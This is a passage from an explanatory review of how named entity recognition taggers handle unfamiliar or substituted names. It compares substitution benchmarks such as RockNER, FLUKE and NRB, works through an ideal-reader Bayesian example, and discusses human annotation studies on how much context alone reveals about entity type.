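Scores also varied widely among names from the same country. With the BiLSTM-CRF, the best names all scored above 98, while "Trinity Washington" scored 37.8 and the Vietnamese name "My On" scored 37.9. Without "My On", the Vietnamese average would be 86.6 instead of 84.2, so that one name of the 20 accounts for about a fifth of the drop. Both names are hard for reasons besides rarity, since "Washington" suggests a place and "My On" consists of two common English words. "My On" was even harder for BERT because Agarwal and colleagues used a version that ignores capitals, so it received the name as "my on".

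On Ethiopian, Nigerian and Filipino names, BERT scored below two older taggers, the BiLSTM-CRF in the table and a second BiLSTM-CRF that also took the letters of each word as input.

### Replacing places and organisations too

In a second test, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the names of people, places and organisations all at once, using either Indian or Vietnamese names. They sorted the organisations by hand into kinds such as banks, airlines, political parties and sports teams, and replaced each with one of the same kind, because a newspaper's name would make no sense in a sentence about withdrawing money from a bank. They did not replace international bodies such as the United Nations or any names of the "miscellaneous" type.

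| Names | BERT precision | BERT recall | BERT F1 | BiLSTM-CRF precision | BiLSTM-CRF recall | BiLSTM-CRF F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.5 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Indian | 95.6 | 87.8 | 91.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 80.7 |
| Vietnamese | 96.2 | 81.5 | 88.2 | 74.3 | 73.0 | 73.6 |

Precision could have fallen this time, because a new organisation that the tagger labels as a person counts as a false positive for the person class. The BiLSTM-CRF's precision fell by nearly 17 points with Vietnamese names, but BERT's did not.

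In the Vietnamese version, BERT mostly left names unlabelled and rarely gave them the wrong type. Out of every 100 name words, it labelled 81.5 correctly. Its precision was 96.2, so it can have given a wrong name label to only about 3 of the other 18.5, and at least 15 got no name label at all. By the same calculation, the BiLSTM-CRF could have given a wrong name label to about 25 of the 27 name words it missed, so most of its misses could be errors of type.

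*Entity-Switched Datasets* gives examples in which a BiLSTM-CRF tagger mislabelled replacement names even though the context seems to make their type clear. In "Bottom team X", it labelled "Hyderabad" a location and "Ha Long Bay" a person. After the words "the Italian newspaper", it labelled the Indian paper *Hari Bhoomi* and the Vietnamese paper *Tien Phong* as persons. In a dateline where "ROME" had stood before the date, it gave "Thevaiyur" no label and included the date in the location "Ha Long Bay". Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such systems probably ignore predictive contexts and rely mostly on the word itself.

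That is a fair reading of these sentences for the BiLSTM-CRF. Anything that follows "newspaper" in that position is a newspaper, whatever its name. The tagger correctly labelled the players introduced as "German" whether their names were German, Indian or Vietnamese, so an Indian name after the word "Italian" need not have confused it. It also made one of its errors in the original text, where it took Costa for a place although an assault had "left Costa with a broken nose".

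But these are selected examples from the oldest of the three taggers, and nobody counted how often such contexts occur or how often the tagger failed in them. BERT's precision suggests that it made few errors of this kind. It typically failed by missing a name, and a context like "Bottom team X" helps less in finding the name when X looks like an ordinary lowercase word.

### Whether rarity explains the differences between countries

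Vietnamese names might be hard for models to recognize because they are rare in the training data, have an unusual form, or look like other words. Studies of medical records distinguish between these explanations better than the CoNLL tests do. Hospitals must remove patients' names from notes before sharing them (de-identification), and a missed name reveals a patient's identity.

*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine systems, including general-purpose taggers and commercial services, on 16,000 notes. To make the notes, the researchers prepared 100 templates from hospital discharge notes and filled them with names from sixteen lists. Some lists contained White Americans' names of high, medium and very low popularity. Others contained names of medium popularity used mainly by Black, Asian or Hispanic people.

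Popular names were the easiest to find. But the systems found the rarest White names, with first names that occurred exactly five times in the American records for the 2000s, more reliably than the more common Asian names. Rarity in the population can't be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it, because a name's frequency among babies is only a rough guide to its frequency in a tagger's training text. *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) found a similar gap between White names and others, and attributed it partly to training data with more White names.

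The nine systems had the most trouble with names that have another meaning in English, and missed "An Dizon" and "An Son" most often. In *Behind the Mask* (2022), another test of systems that hide personal data, the miss rate was 42% for first names with a second meaning and 24% for other first names. Short names were also harder to find than those of six or seven letters.

Double meanings don't account for the gaps between groups. When Xiao and colleagues used only first names with a second meaning, such as Faith, Prince and Young, the order of the groups changed little for most systems. *Behind the Mask* reports that the systems missed "Blessing", a mainly Black name, far more often than "Joy", and "Egypt" more often than "Georgia". The words in each pair are similar in meaning, so the systems had presumably learned which of them people use as names.

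The gaps between ethnic groups are mostly small compared with the differences between systems. Recall ranged from 62.9% for spaCy to 97.4% for flair, another general-purpose tagger. In the most uneven system, recall for the four ethnic groups differed from overall recall by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 0.6 points in flair.

Some results in this study suggest that the systems also used context. Two of the templates on which they did worst had long medication histories with names scattered through them, and the surrounding text gave almost no clue. Most systems also did better when a name's usual gender matched the context, for example when a woman's name followed "Mrs.", though the margins of error were wide. Neither the surrounding text nor the gender match would affect a system that used only the name.

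Similar differences appear outside NER. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) replaced people's names in passages that BERT had to answer questions about. BERT's accuracy was lower with Chinese names than with American names, by 8.4 points on one dataset and 9.8 points on another. The gaps were smaller for models that were generally more robust to renaming.

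A more recent test showed larger drops, but they are harder to attribute to names. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on hospital notes with American identifiers, and it found 99% of those identifiers. When they put in identifiers from other countries, recall fell to 80% for Mandarin and 75% for Bengali. They had changed addresses, telephone numbers and hospital names as well as people's names, and nobody knows how much each contributed. Llama-70B, a large language model they prompted without fine-tuning, kept a recall of at least 95% in all five languages, but partly by marking too much. Even on notes with American identifiers, a quarter of what it marked was ordinary text.

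### RockNER and names chosen to be hard

*RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest drops. Its first author is not the Lin cited for the permutation tests. The paper's program, also called RockNER, alters the OntoNotes test set in two ways, which can be used separately or together.

To replace a name, the program first links it to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. The entry for "Beijing" gives a narrow class, "big city", and the program picks another member of that class, such as Bari in Italy. There are 1,090 of these classes, so the program can replace a law with another law and a road with another road. For people, it instead builds names from random first, middle and last names. It replaces about 93% of the names. After replacement, 31% of the distinct words in the test names also occur in names in the training data,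 down from 68%. For countries, cities and states, the share falls from 76% to 17%.

To change the context, the program blanks out up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence. It fills each gap with a word that BERT ranks between 100th and 200th, so that the new words are unusual but still grammatical. It generates several candidate sentences and picks one on which a BiLSTM-CRF does worse.

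| Tagger | Original | New names | New contexts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

The figures are F1 scores on OntoNotes. Stanza is a language-processing toolkit, and RoBERTa is a successor to BERT. The taggers rank in the same order in every column, so the ordinary test ranked them correctly, though it gave little indication of how far their scores would drop.

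Lin and colleagues conclude that taggers memorise patterns in names and don't make proper use of context, since new names lowered the taggers' scores far more than new contexts did. But according to a footnote, they gave each candidate name to the tested taggers as a sentence by itself and kept only names that the taggers labelled incorrectly. The scores on new names are therefore for names chosen because the taggers got them wrong without context.

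Besides ensuring that the names are new, this filter removes the many new names whose form reveals their type. For example, a tagger that can tell from the name "Northfield University" that it is an organisation needs no context to label it correctly. Because RockNER leaves out such names, RoBERTa-CRF's score of 63.4 is not an estimate of how it would do on new names in general.

Filtering of this kind is known to lower scores. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removed test examples that were easy for a chosen model, then tested eighteen models on the rest, using reading and reasoning tasks rather than NER. On one of the tasks, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The filtered sets were especially hard for models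 built on the same pretrained network as the filter, and they contained an unusually large share of examples on which human annotators disagreed.

The filter also allows a reading of RockNER's result that favours the taggers. RoBERTa-CRF found 62.6% of the replaced names with the right boundaries and type. If it had mislabelled those names when they stood alone, the rest of the sentence must have helped it get them right, which would mean it used context more often than not. The true share of names that context helped with may be lower, because the footnote doesn't say whether every tagger had to mislabel a name or only one, or whether the filter applied to the random persons' names. A lone name is also a strange input, so some of the improvement may come from having a normal sentence around it.

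The comparison between new names and new contexts is even weaker, because nearly every name is replaced but, on average, fewer than two context words per sentence are. The new words are BERT's predictions of what fits the gap, so they often preserve the contextual clue, and prepositions such as "in" never change. Lin and colleagues also chose the new names to be hard for the tested taggers, but chose the new contexts to be hard for the BiLSTM-CRF alone. The BiLSTM-CRF lost 9% of its score to new contexts, while the other taggers lost 5% or 6%. A small loss from such a mild change doesn't show that context matters little to a tagger.

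RoBERTa-CRF marked 14.3% of the replaced names with the right boundaries but the wrong type, and missed 10.8%. For the few hundred names that the program had not replaced, the shares were 4.5% and 7.1%. The error that grew most was confusing natural places, such as mountains and seas, with countries and cities. In many sentences either kind of place would fit, so a tagger that confuses them has not necessarily ignored the context.

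Lin and colleagues also give examples that they think the tagger should have got right from context. In "Next is A.A. Sidhu, a host of Beijing Tiyu Guangbo", it labelled the broadcaster as a person, which is hard to justify given the context. Other examples are less convincing. In "the 12th floor of Jim Henson Company Lot", it labelled "Jim Henson Company" as an organisation, which is true of the company, but the correct answer was the whole name, including "Lot", as a building or site. When "Danish Realm" replaced "China", it labelled only "Danish", as a nationality. The original names in these sentences were easier in form as well as more familiar.

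### Generated names and the word "Dodo"

In *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022) tested three widely used toolkits on OntoNotes. They took most of their replacement names from Faker, a program that generates fake personal data for a given country, and did not choose names for their difficulty. In four of their six altered test sets, they replaced people's names with American, Indian, Indian women's or Thai women's names. In the fifth, they replaced countries, cities and states with Irish place names, and in the sixth, they changed every person's name to "Dodo".

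| Names of persons | Stanza | spaCy | Spark NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3 (88.7) | 93.5 (89.1) | 93.1 (88.6) |
| "Dodo" | 93.0 (88.7) | 91.5 (88.3) | 83.0 (86.2) |
| American | 88.2 (87.8) | 92.1 (88.8) | 90.5 (88.1) |
| Indian | 90.4 (88.0) | 90.8 (88.3) | 91.2 (88.0) |
| Thai women's | 80.8 (85.6) | 83.6 (86.7) | 80.6 (85.2) |

The figures are mention-level F1 for persons, with F1 over all eighteen types in brackets.

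The overall scores fell by at most a little over three points, even when the score for persons fell by ten or more. Persons make up less than a fifth of the mentions in the test set, and the dates, sums of money and other names stayed the same. A single overall score can therefore hide a serious failure on one entity type.

F1 fell the most for place names, from about 95 to between 68 and 74, which brought the overall scores down to between 80 and 83. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suggest that taggers memorise places more than persons. About 76% of the words in the test set's place names also occur in the training data, compared with 61% for persons, and the training data contain fewer distinct place names and repeat them more often.

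That explanation is plausible, but the replacements were also flawed. The test replaced countries, cities and states with Irish place names, so "talks between France and Germany" could become talks between two Irish towns. For a place name of several words, the program generated one place name and added a suffix for each further word, so "New York City" would become a place that does not exist. People's names had a similar flaw, since a three-word name became a first name and two surnames.

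These constructions may explain why American names lowered Stanza's score for persons by five points, even though common American names had raised the scores of all three taggers in *Entity-Switched Datasets*. Unfamiliar names are an unlikely cause, since the tagger was trained on American news. Odd combinations, and the stricter rule that a tagger must get the whole mention right, are more likely causes.

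The "Dodo" test was meant to show whether taggers use context when the name gives no clue to the entity type. But only persons were called Dodo, so a tagger that treats any strange capitalised word as a person would label every Dodo correctly without using the context. Stanza lost only 0.3 points and did better with "Dodo" than with American names, but for this reason its result is not strong evidence that it uses context. The test would be more convincing if places and organisations had also been called Dodo, because taggers could then separate them only by context. Spark NLP lost ten points on the same test. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam found this strange, but took it as a sign that taggers memorise some of the names that occur in both the training and the test data.

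In *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack*, Das and Paik (2022) replaced each name with one of a different type, so that taggers could not succeed by such a habit. "London", for example, could appear where a person's name had been. All four taggers they tested scored much lower on five datasets. However, the new names point to the wrong answer, as did the shuffled names that Ghaddar and colleagues used, and nobody knows how well a careful reader would do.

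Both studies tested Stanza on OntoNotes, so its results also give some idea of how much RockNER's filter matters. Stanza lost 32 points over all names in RockNER. With unfiltered names, it lost 27 points on places and at most 13 on persons. So large drops can occur without a filter, at least for places. But in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, which used real places and organisations that suited their sentences, BERT lost at most six points. Running RockNER with random names from the same narrow classes, without the filter, would show how much of its drop comes from the filter.

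### When unfamiliar names are easier

Most of these studies report only the net change in score, which can hide gains and losses that offset each other. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) counts both. It tests seventeen kinds of small alteration to test sentences, using about 100 sentences for each. GPT-4o, a large language model, writes the altered versions, and human annotators check them. For NER, the sentences come from Few-NERD, a collection of labelled Wikipedia sentences.

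The score U measures how unstable a tagger is:

U = (100 / N) × Σᵢ | mᵢ − oᵢ |

where N is the number of sentences, and oᵢ and mᵢ are the tagger's F1 on sentence i before and after the change. If one sentence goes from 1 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 1, the average F1 is unchanged but U is 50.

The name-origin test replaces the original names with names from regions such as Africa, Central Asia and Oceania. U averaged 25.8 over eight models, more than twice the figure for any other alteration. It ranged from 22.0 for GPT-5 to 29.0 for T5, a smaller fine-tuned model. The test has so few sentences that the margins of error are about five points either way, which makes the ranking of the models unreliable.

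Otmakhova and colleagues report that in most cases the models found the unfamiliar names easier to identify, so a U of 25.8 does not indicate a heavy loss. They don't explain why the names were easier. One possibility is that GPT-4o tends to pick typical names whose type is obvious, while Wikipedia has many films, bands and products with misleading names. A tagger can therefore depend on names and still do better when unfamiliar ones replace the originals.

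Changing capitals gave an average U of 11.5, with a range from 0.9 for BERT to 19.3 for GPT-2. Changing punctuation gave 7.8. Neither change replaces the names, so these results show that taggers also depend on how a name is written.

FLUKE is less controlled than the other tests. Its name-origin alteration also replaces common nouns with local equivalents, such as "bat" with "lakau", so the context changes along with the names. After the alteration, a majority of annotators chose the same label for only 59% of the sentences. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the two reasoning models, also ran at a setting that makes their answers vary between runs. Since U counts every change, some of their instability would presumably appear even if the sentence stayed the same.

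The tests also differ in what they hold fixed and how they choose the replacement names, so their performance drops can't be compared directly.

| Test | What stays fixed | How it chose the new names |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, persons only | Everything except persons' names | Common names from 15 countries, one name for all persons at a time |
| Agarwal and colleagues, three types | Context, "miscellaneous" names and the kind of organisation | Random choice from lists of Indian or Vietnamese names |
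| Xiao and colleagues | 100 templates of hospital notes | Lists by gender, ethnic group, popularity and decade |
| RockNER, new names | Context and, except for persons, the narrow class of each name | Wikidata names that the tested taggers mislabelled standing alone; random combinations for persons |
| RockNER, new contexts | Names and most of the context | Kept the original names |
| Vajjala and Balasubramaniam | Everything except persons or except places | Faker's names for a given country, or "Dodo" |
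| FLUKE, name origin | Most of the sentence, but not all common nouns | GPT-4o's choice for a given region, with human checks |

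## The view that relying on names is reasonable

If names are legitimate evidence, a substitution test removes information that even a perfect reader would use. On this view, a drop in a model's score shows a flaw only if it is larger than a perfect reader's would be.

If an unfamiliar real name replaces "James" in "James won the league", the example from Ghaddar and colleagues, the winner's entity type is as uncertain as it would be with a random string. The critics' data contain similar cases. Agarwal and colleagues altered a sentence that includes the words "Nader Jokhadar had given Syria the lead with a well-struck header". Only a person can score with a header, but the side that took the lead could be a country, labelled here as a location, or a club, labelled as an organisation. When they replaced "Syria" with the Indian place name "Thungapuram", a BiLSTM-CRF gave the new name no label.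 They concede that the sentence is hard and that a known name would have been easier to detect.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the general argument, though for other language tasks. They separate cues that a model should ignore from cues that it needs but that do not settle the answer alone. In a film review, the director's name has no bearing on whether the review is favourable. The word "not" does matter, because nobody can tell whether "The differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier statement without reading it. To tell such cases apart, they define a cue's probability of necessity:

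PN = P( the right label changes when another word replaces the cue | cue, context, label )

The replacement can be any word that fits the context. In "James won the league", PN is high because "Arsenal", which would change the type, fits as well as "Maria". In "My name is X", PN is zero for the type because only a person's name fits. Whether a name is necessary for determining the type therefore depends on the sentence. Joshi and colleagues argue that even an ideal model must rely on necessary cues, and that this is a fault only when the model ignores other cues it also needs.

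Their distinction shows what is odd about substitution tests, which replace a name with another of the same type and treat any change in the tagger's answer as a failure. That would be fair if the name were irrelevant, but the tagger has only the sentence as evidence, and the sentence doesn't show that the tester chose a name of the same type.

Joshi and colleagues also show how much a measured failure can depend on the test. They used two sets of sentence pairs to test whether models assume that one sentence follows from another just because the two share words. On pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, RoBERTa was right 56.2% of the time in the harder set and 93.6% in the other. The harder set also contained constructions rare in the training data, such as passives. Replacement names can add difficulties in the same way, as "Hyderabad" did by suggesting a place.

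A correlation between names and entity types is not in itself a fault. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that individual features of a text almost always correlate with labels, so deciding which correlations threaten a model's reliability requires knowledge of the domain.

### What an ideal reader would do

Imagine a reader who knows exactly how often each name and each context occurs with each type, and who combines the two without error. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a mention has type A and not type B are

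P(A | name, context) / P(B | name, context) = P(A) / P(B) × P(name, context | A) / P(name, context | B)

Suppose also that name and context are independent once the type is fixed, so that people called James occur in the same contexts as people called Maria. The last ratio then splits in two:

odds of A = P(A) / P(B) × P(name | A) / P(name | B) × P(context | A) / P(context | B)

The first factor is the prior odds, which depend only on how common the types are. The other two are likelihood ratios, one for the name and one for the context, and each multiplies the odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In "Talks with X resumed on Monday", the context's ratio is close to 1, so the type has to be judged from the name. A constraining context never occurs with the wrong type, so its ratio is infinite and no name can outweigh it.

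An invented example shows what this implies for a substitution test. It has two equally common entity types. Each name favours one type by 50 to 1, so the type it suggests is right 50 times out of 51. Sixty percent of contexts are neutral, and the other 40% each favour one type by 200 to 1, so the type they suggest is right 200 times out of 201.

In a neutral context, the ideal reader follows the name and is right 98.0% of the time. In an informative context, the name and the context usually agree, and the odds are then 10,000 to 1. When they conflict, the context wins by 200 to 50, or 4 to 1. The reader therefore always follows an informative context and is right 99.5% of the time. Overall accuracy is

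0.6 × 50/51 + 0.4 × 200/201 = 98.6%

Now replace every name with one that says nothing about its type. In neutral contexts the reader can only guess, and accuracy falls to

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 200/201 = 69.8%

The ideal reader has lost almost 29 points without making an avoidable mistake. The whole loss comes from the neutral contexts, so its size depends on how common they are. If 20% of the contexts were neutral, the loss would be just under 10 points, and at 90% it would be 43.

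Two other readers do worse than this one. One uses only the name, the other uses only the context, and both guess when they have no evidence.

| Reader | Original names | Uninformative names | Names that suggest the wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 98.6 | 69.8 | 39.8 |
| Uses only the name | 98.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Uses only the context | 69.8 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

The figures are the percentages of mentions that were given the right type. In the last column, each new name favours the wrong type by 50 to 1, and the readers do not know that the original name was replaced.

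The reader who uses only the context scores the same when the names change, but scores 29 points below the ideal reader on the original text, so a tagger whose score doesn't drop is not necessarily a good one. The reader who ignores context does almost as well as the ideal reader on the original text, and an ordinary test would hardly distinguish them. When the names are uninformative, this reader's score drops by 48 points. About 19 of those points are lost because the reader ignores context, and the ideal reader would lose the other 29 too.

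RoBERTa-CRF also lost 29 points when RockNER replaced the names in OntoNotes. The match is a coincidence, since the example's figures are invented, but the example shows that a model could lose that much even if it used context perfectly. The ideal reader loses even more, 59 points, when names suggest the wrong type. A very low score on a test that uses such names is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of what a good reader would score.

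The example leaves out several features of real tagging. Its readers know where the names are, whereas a tagger has to find them, and BERT's main failure with Vietnamese names was to leave them unlabelled. Real taggers also choose between more than two types. Two other differences should make the ideal reader's loss smaller. Real replacement names usually give some information, because capitals and endings are still clues, and names are often repeated. If an article mentions an unfamiliar name five times, at least one of those sentences may make its type clear.

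The assumption that the name and the context are independent often fails too. "Philadelphia" usually suggests a place and a match score suggests a team, so the formula treats them as conflicting evidence. But many teams are named after cities, and those teams are the organisations that appear in match reports. Once a reader knows the sentence is a sports result, "Philadelphia" is hardly evidence against a team. A reader who multiplied the two ratios as if they were independent would give the name too much weight.

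Finally, a tagger has to estimate the odds that the ideal reader knows. Ghaddar and colleagues give the example "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", which is about a Japanese city. They hid the name and used a simple language model, trained on five-word sequences from Wikipedia, to predict its type. The model gave location a probability of 61%, organisation 28% and person 11%. That favours a location over a person by less than 6 to 1, and in most text the name "Obama" favours a person much more strongly. A tagger with those estimates could combine its evidence perfectly and still answer "person". Its mistake would be to underestimate the phrase "is located in", which any English speaker would treat as nearly conclusive evidence against a person.

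### What people can tell from the context alone

How much a good reader would lose depends on how often context determines a name's type, which human judgments can help estimate. Agarwal and colleagues showed annotators sentences from CoNLL-2003 with one word hidden and asked whether it was part of a person, organisation, location or miscellaneous name, or not part of a name. Three people judged each sentence and could choose more than one answer, and the answer with the most votes became the group's label. To exclude careless annotators, the researchers repeated one sentence in every batch of ten and included another that matched or closely resembled a sentence in the instructions.

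They chose the sentences so that their context-only BiLSTM-CRF had labelled 20 of the hidden words correctly and 200 incorrectly. In a second study, annotators saw the same 200 words without the sentences.

| What people saw | Cases | Right label | Another label | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, where the tagger was right | 20 | 17 (85%) | 1 | 2 |
| Context, where the tagger was wrong | 200 | 47 (23.5%) | 111 (55.5%) | 42 (21%) |
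| The word alone, for the same 200 | 200 | 132 (66%) | not reported | not reported |

In more than half of the cases the tagger got wrong, people relying on the context also gave a wrong answer, and in another fifth they did not agree on one. In one sentence, somebody was "put to death in X's electric chair". X was Florida, a location, but the annotators reached no majority. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that taggers may largely ignore context because it so often needs correcting by the name, and because taggers lack the reasoning ability to combine the two. They conclude that taggers could use context "only a bit better, if we want to emulate humans."

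The word alone was far more useful. The name-only regression labeled 146 of the 200 words correctly. People were right about 116 of those, and about 16 of the 54 that the regression got wrong. Most of the disagreements came from the dataset's conventions. For example, people called Philadelphia a place, while the regression had learned that in Reuters stories it is usually a team, so in the formula's terms they were using different odds for the same name. When the word did refer to the city, people were right and the regression was wrong.

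The gap between 66% and 23.5% is weaker evidence for relying on names than it looks, because all 200 cases were ones that a context-only tagger got wrong, which favours the name. A balanced comparison would also require repeating the study on words that a name-only tagger got wrong.

The selection also means that 23.5% is not the share of all sentences in which people can infer the type. The context-only tagger found 52.1% of the name words in the test set. If people could label 85% of those and 23.5% of the rest, they would correctly label roughly 56% of all name words. But the samples were small. The 85% comes from 17 out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%, so the estimate could range from 45% to 61%. Even this range is only a guide, because the samples mixed name words with ordinary ones.

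Some of the published examples show that the study measured more than the use of context to determine type. In three of the seven sentences given to illustrate failures, the hidden word was not part of a name. In one, students had fought with "restaurant owners in X", and people reasonably answered "location", but the hidden word was "October".

In other examples, people seem better at using context than they were, because they could still see the rest of a longer name, as the taggers could. This applies to five of the seven sentences that illustrate success, including "Gulf X Mexico", "Sangetsu Co X" and "X A. Cooke will retire as president". Only two depended on the words around the whole name, and one of those was a list of Asian countries.

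A person's wrong answer doesn't prove that the context was too weak. A sentence about the "former interior minister X Grelombe and his son" can only refer to a person, but most people said "organisation", while context-only BERT got it right. BERT was right in 49.3% of the cases where people had failed, compared with 65.9% where they had succeeded. Some of those answers must be luck, but Agarwal and colleagues suspect that BERT had also met similar contexts in training. The training data are full of football results, for example, and when the researchers hid "Celta" in the league table row "X Vigo 15 5 5 5 17 17 20", people thought the word was not part of a name, while the context-only BiLSTM-CRF correctly labelled it as an organisation.

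The annotators also saw only one sentence at a time. This was fair, because the taggers did too, but their results understate what a reader of the whole article could infer. *IRC-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of the difference, for the harder problem of working out which entity a text is about. When names were removed from first-person reminiscences, GPT-4o identified the missing entity 33.5% of the time from the whole passage, but only 12.9% from a single sentence.

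### How much people lose on unfamiliar names

Epure and Hennequin (2023), in *A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition*, came close to giving people a substitution test, which none of these studies did. They took requests for music recommendations from Reddit, converted them to lower case and removed most of the punctuation. Nine colleagues then marked the names of artists and works without looking anything up, and recorded whether they already knew each one. Epure and Hennequin compared the colleagues' results with those of a fine-tuned BERT. A name counted as seen if it occurred in BERT's training data or was prominent enough on Wikipedia, from which BERT had learned. It counted as unseen if it had no Wikipedia entry and the annotators did not know it.

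| Recall | Artists, seen | Artists, unseen | Works, seen | Works, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| People | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

With unfamiliar names, BERT lost 12 points on both artists and works, while people lost 14 on artists and 8 on works. Scores varied between annotators by more than these differences, so the study is not evidence that unfamiliar names lowered BERT's scores more than people's. BERT found more of the unfamiliar names than people did, but it also marked more text that was not a name.

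This supports the view that some loss is normal, at least for this kind of text. One request, "songs bands similar to sales getting it on off and on and porches mood", names two artists and three works. Without capitals, a reader who does not know them can hardly tell where one name ends and the next begins. The researchers wrote the correct labels with access to the original capitals and punctuation and to search engines, so some of what counted as human error was unavoidable.

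Unlike substitution tests, the comparison put seen and unseen names in different sentences, so people may have done worse on unseen names partly because the contexts were less helpful. Epure and Hennequin warn against treating human performance as a ceiling, since that would mean accepting errors on about a third of the works.

People also struggle with misleading names. In a survey reported in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025), untrained volunteers recognised 97% of common personal names as people, but only 66% of personal names that resemble those of places, minerals or other things.

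### What the critics can reply

The human study also contains evidence against taggers. In 47 of the 200 cases, people could infer the right label from a sentence that the context-only BiLSTM-CRF got wrong, so the model had left usable information unused. Agarwal and colleagues report that in 22 of these 47, a tagger that read only the text before the word, or one that read only the text after it, gave the right answer. The same kind of network could therefore use the information in those cases, but failed to do so when it combined the two sides.

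It is less certain what the 47 cases show about ordinary taggers, because the errors came from a tagger that could not see the word. A full tagger may have labelled many of the same words correctly by using the name. Ignoring context does not cause errors as long as the name gives the right answer. It starts to matter when an unfamiliar name appears, so a tagger could have this weakness without losing any points on CoNLL-2003.

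A better reply is that an ideal reader would not lose accuracy where the context is informative. In the invented example, its accuracy in such contexts is 99.5% both before and after the names change. If taggers behaved like this reader, their new errors would be concentrated in sentences that leave the type open. But a BiLSTM-CRF also made errors where the context was clear. For example, it labelled a newspaper as a person directly after the words "the Italian newspaper".

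The defence also depends on neutral contexts being common. Collins and Singer, in *Unsupervised Models for Named Entity Classification*, found that for many names the spelling and the context are each sufficient to determine the type. They used this overlap to train a classifier from unlabelled text and just seven hand-written rules. For such names, a good reader who loses one kind of evidence should do almost as well with the other. However, "many" is imprecise, and the rough estimate from the human study is consistent with both views. It suggests that people can label around half of the name words in CoNLL-2003 from context.

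An average drop over a whole test set can't settle the dispute unless we know what share of the contexts are neutral. We don't need to know that share to judge errors in constraining contexts, because an ideal reader who knows where the name is would make no errors there, however strange the name.

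## The view that the fault lies only where context settles the type

When a sentence doesn't settle a name's type, even an ideal reader is less accurate if the name is unfamiliar. The narrower criticism of taggers is therefore limited to their errors in constraining contexts, where the sentence does settle the type. Oshin Agarwal, first author of the studies with name-only taggers and with names from fifteen countries, develops this criticism in a doctoral dissertation, *Practical Named Entity Recognition* (2023). Agarwal argues that a tagger should give the right type in a constraining context whatever the name is, but that there is a limit to how well any tagger can handle unfamiliar names.

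### Constraining contexts and the limit they set

The dissertation defines a constraining context as one with strong selectional preferences for an entity type, meaning that its words tend to go with that type, as "abdicate" goes with persons. Agarwal and colleagues' earlier article uses a stricter definition, under which the context must allow only one type. Many useful contexts meet only the looser definition. The article gives "X said" as a pattern that constrains X to be a person, but in business news X is often a company or a ministry, so a tagger that relies on the name in "Microsoft said" has not made a mistake.

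According to Agarwal, the limit depends on how common constraining contexts are, how accurately a program can identify them, and which names the tagger has met in training or pretraining, since in other contexts it has to know the name. A simple formula shows how these combine. Suppose that a tagger knows a share k of the names and gets those right. Suppose also that a share c of all mentions, whether their names are known or not, are in constraining contexts, and that the tagger recognises a share a of those contexts. Then

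share right = k + (1 − k) × c × a

If half of the contexts are constraining and the tagger recognises 80% of them, it gets 94% right when it knows 90% of the names, but only 40% when it knows none. Recognising every constraining context would raise these figures to 95% and 50%. Better use of context would therefore hardly change the score on a test full of familiar names, and even perfect use of it would miss half of the unfamiliar ones. The formula leaves out lucky guesses and clues in a name's form, which raise the score, and misleading names, which lower it.

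Agarwal used human studies to judge whether such a tagger is feasible. The study of CoNLL-2003 sentences with a hidden word suggests that people can label roughly half of the name words from context, though they sometimes miss context that settles the type. The dissertation also develops automatic methods for finding constraining contexts, but for practical purposes it recommends collecting representative training data for each area where a tagger may do badly.

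### How NRB selects its sentences

Ghaddar and colleagues, who objected to random strings as a test, built a benchmark for the narrower criticism that models are at fault only where context settles the type. The benchmark, NRB (short for "name regularity bias"), consists of real Wikipedia sentences in which the name suggests one type and the context another. In their example, "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", the name suggests a person but the context indicates a place.

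1. Find ambiguous names. A Wikipedia disambiguation page lists the articles that one term might refer to, and "Obama" can mean an American president or a Japanese city. In June 2020, Wikipedia had about 30,000 of these pages, with links to 263,000 articles.
2. Look up the type of each article's subject in Freebase, a public database of facts. The subject of this article is a city, so the procedure assumes that "Obama" is a location wherever it occurs in the article. About 107,000 articles had a subject that was a person, a location or an organisation.
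3. Run a standard tagger, Stanford CoreNLP, on the sentences. Keep a sentence only if the tagger gives the name the wrong type with a confidence above 0.85, for example by labelling the city as a person.
4. Hide the name and run a tagger that uses only the context. Keep the sentence only if this tagger puts the right type first, with a probability at least 0.25 higher than that of the second type. For the Obama sentence, the lead was 0.33.

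The context-only tagger is a simple language model. To train it, Ghaddar and colleagues ran the Stanford tagger over all of Wikipedia and replaced each name it found with the name's type. The model then learned which sequences of up to five words are common, such as "LOC is located in". To classify a hidden name, it puts each type in the gap and compares how probable the resulting sentences are.

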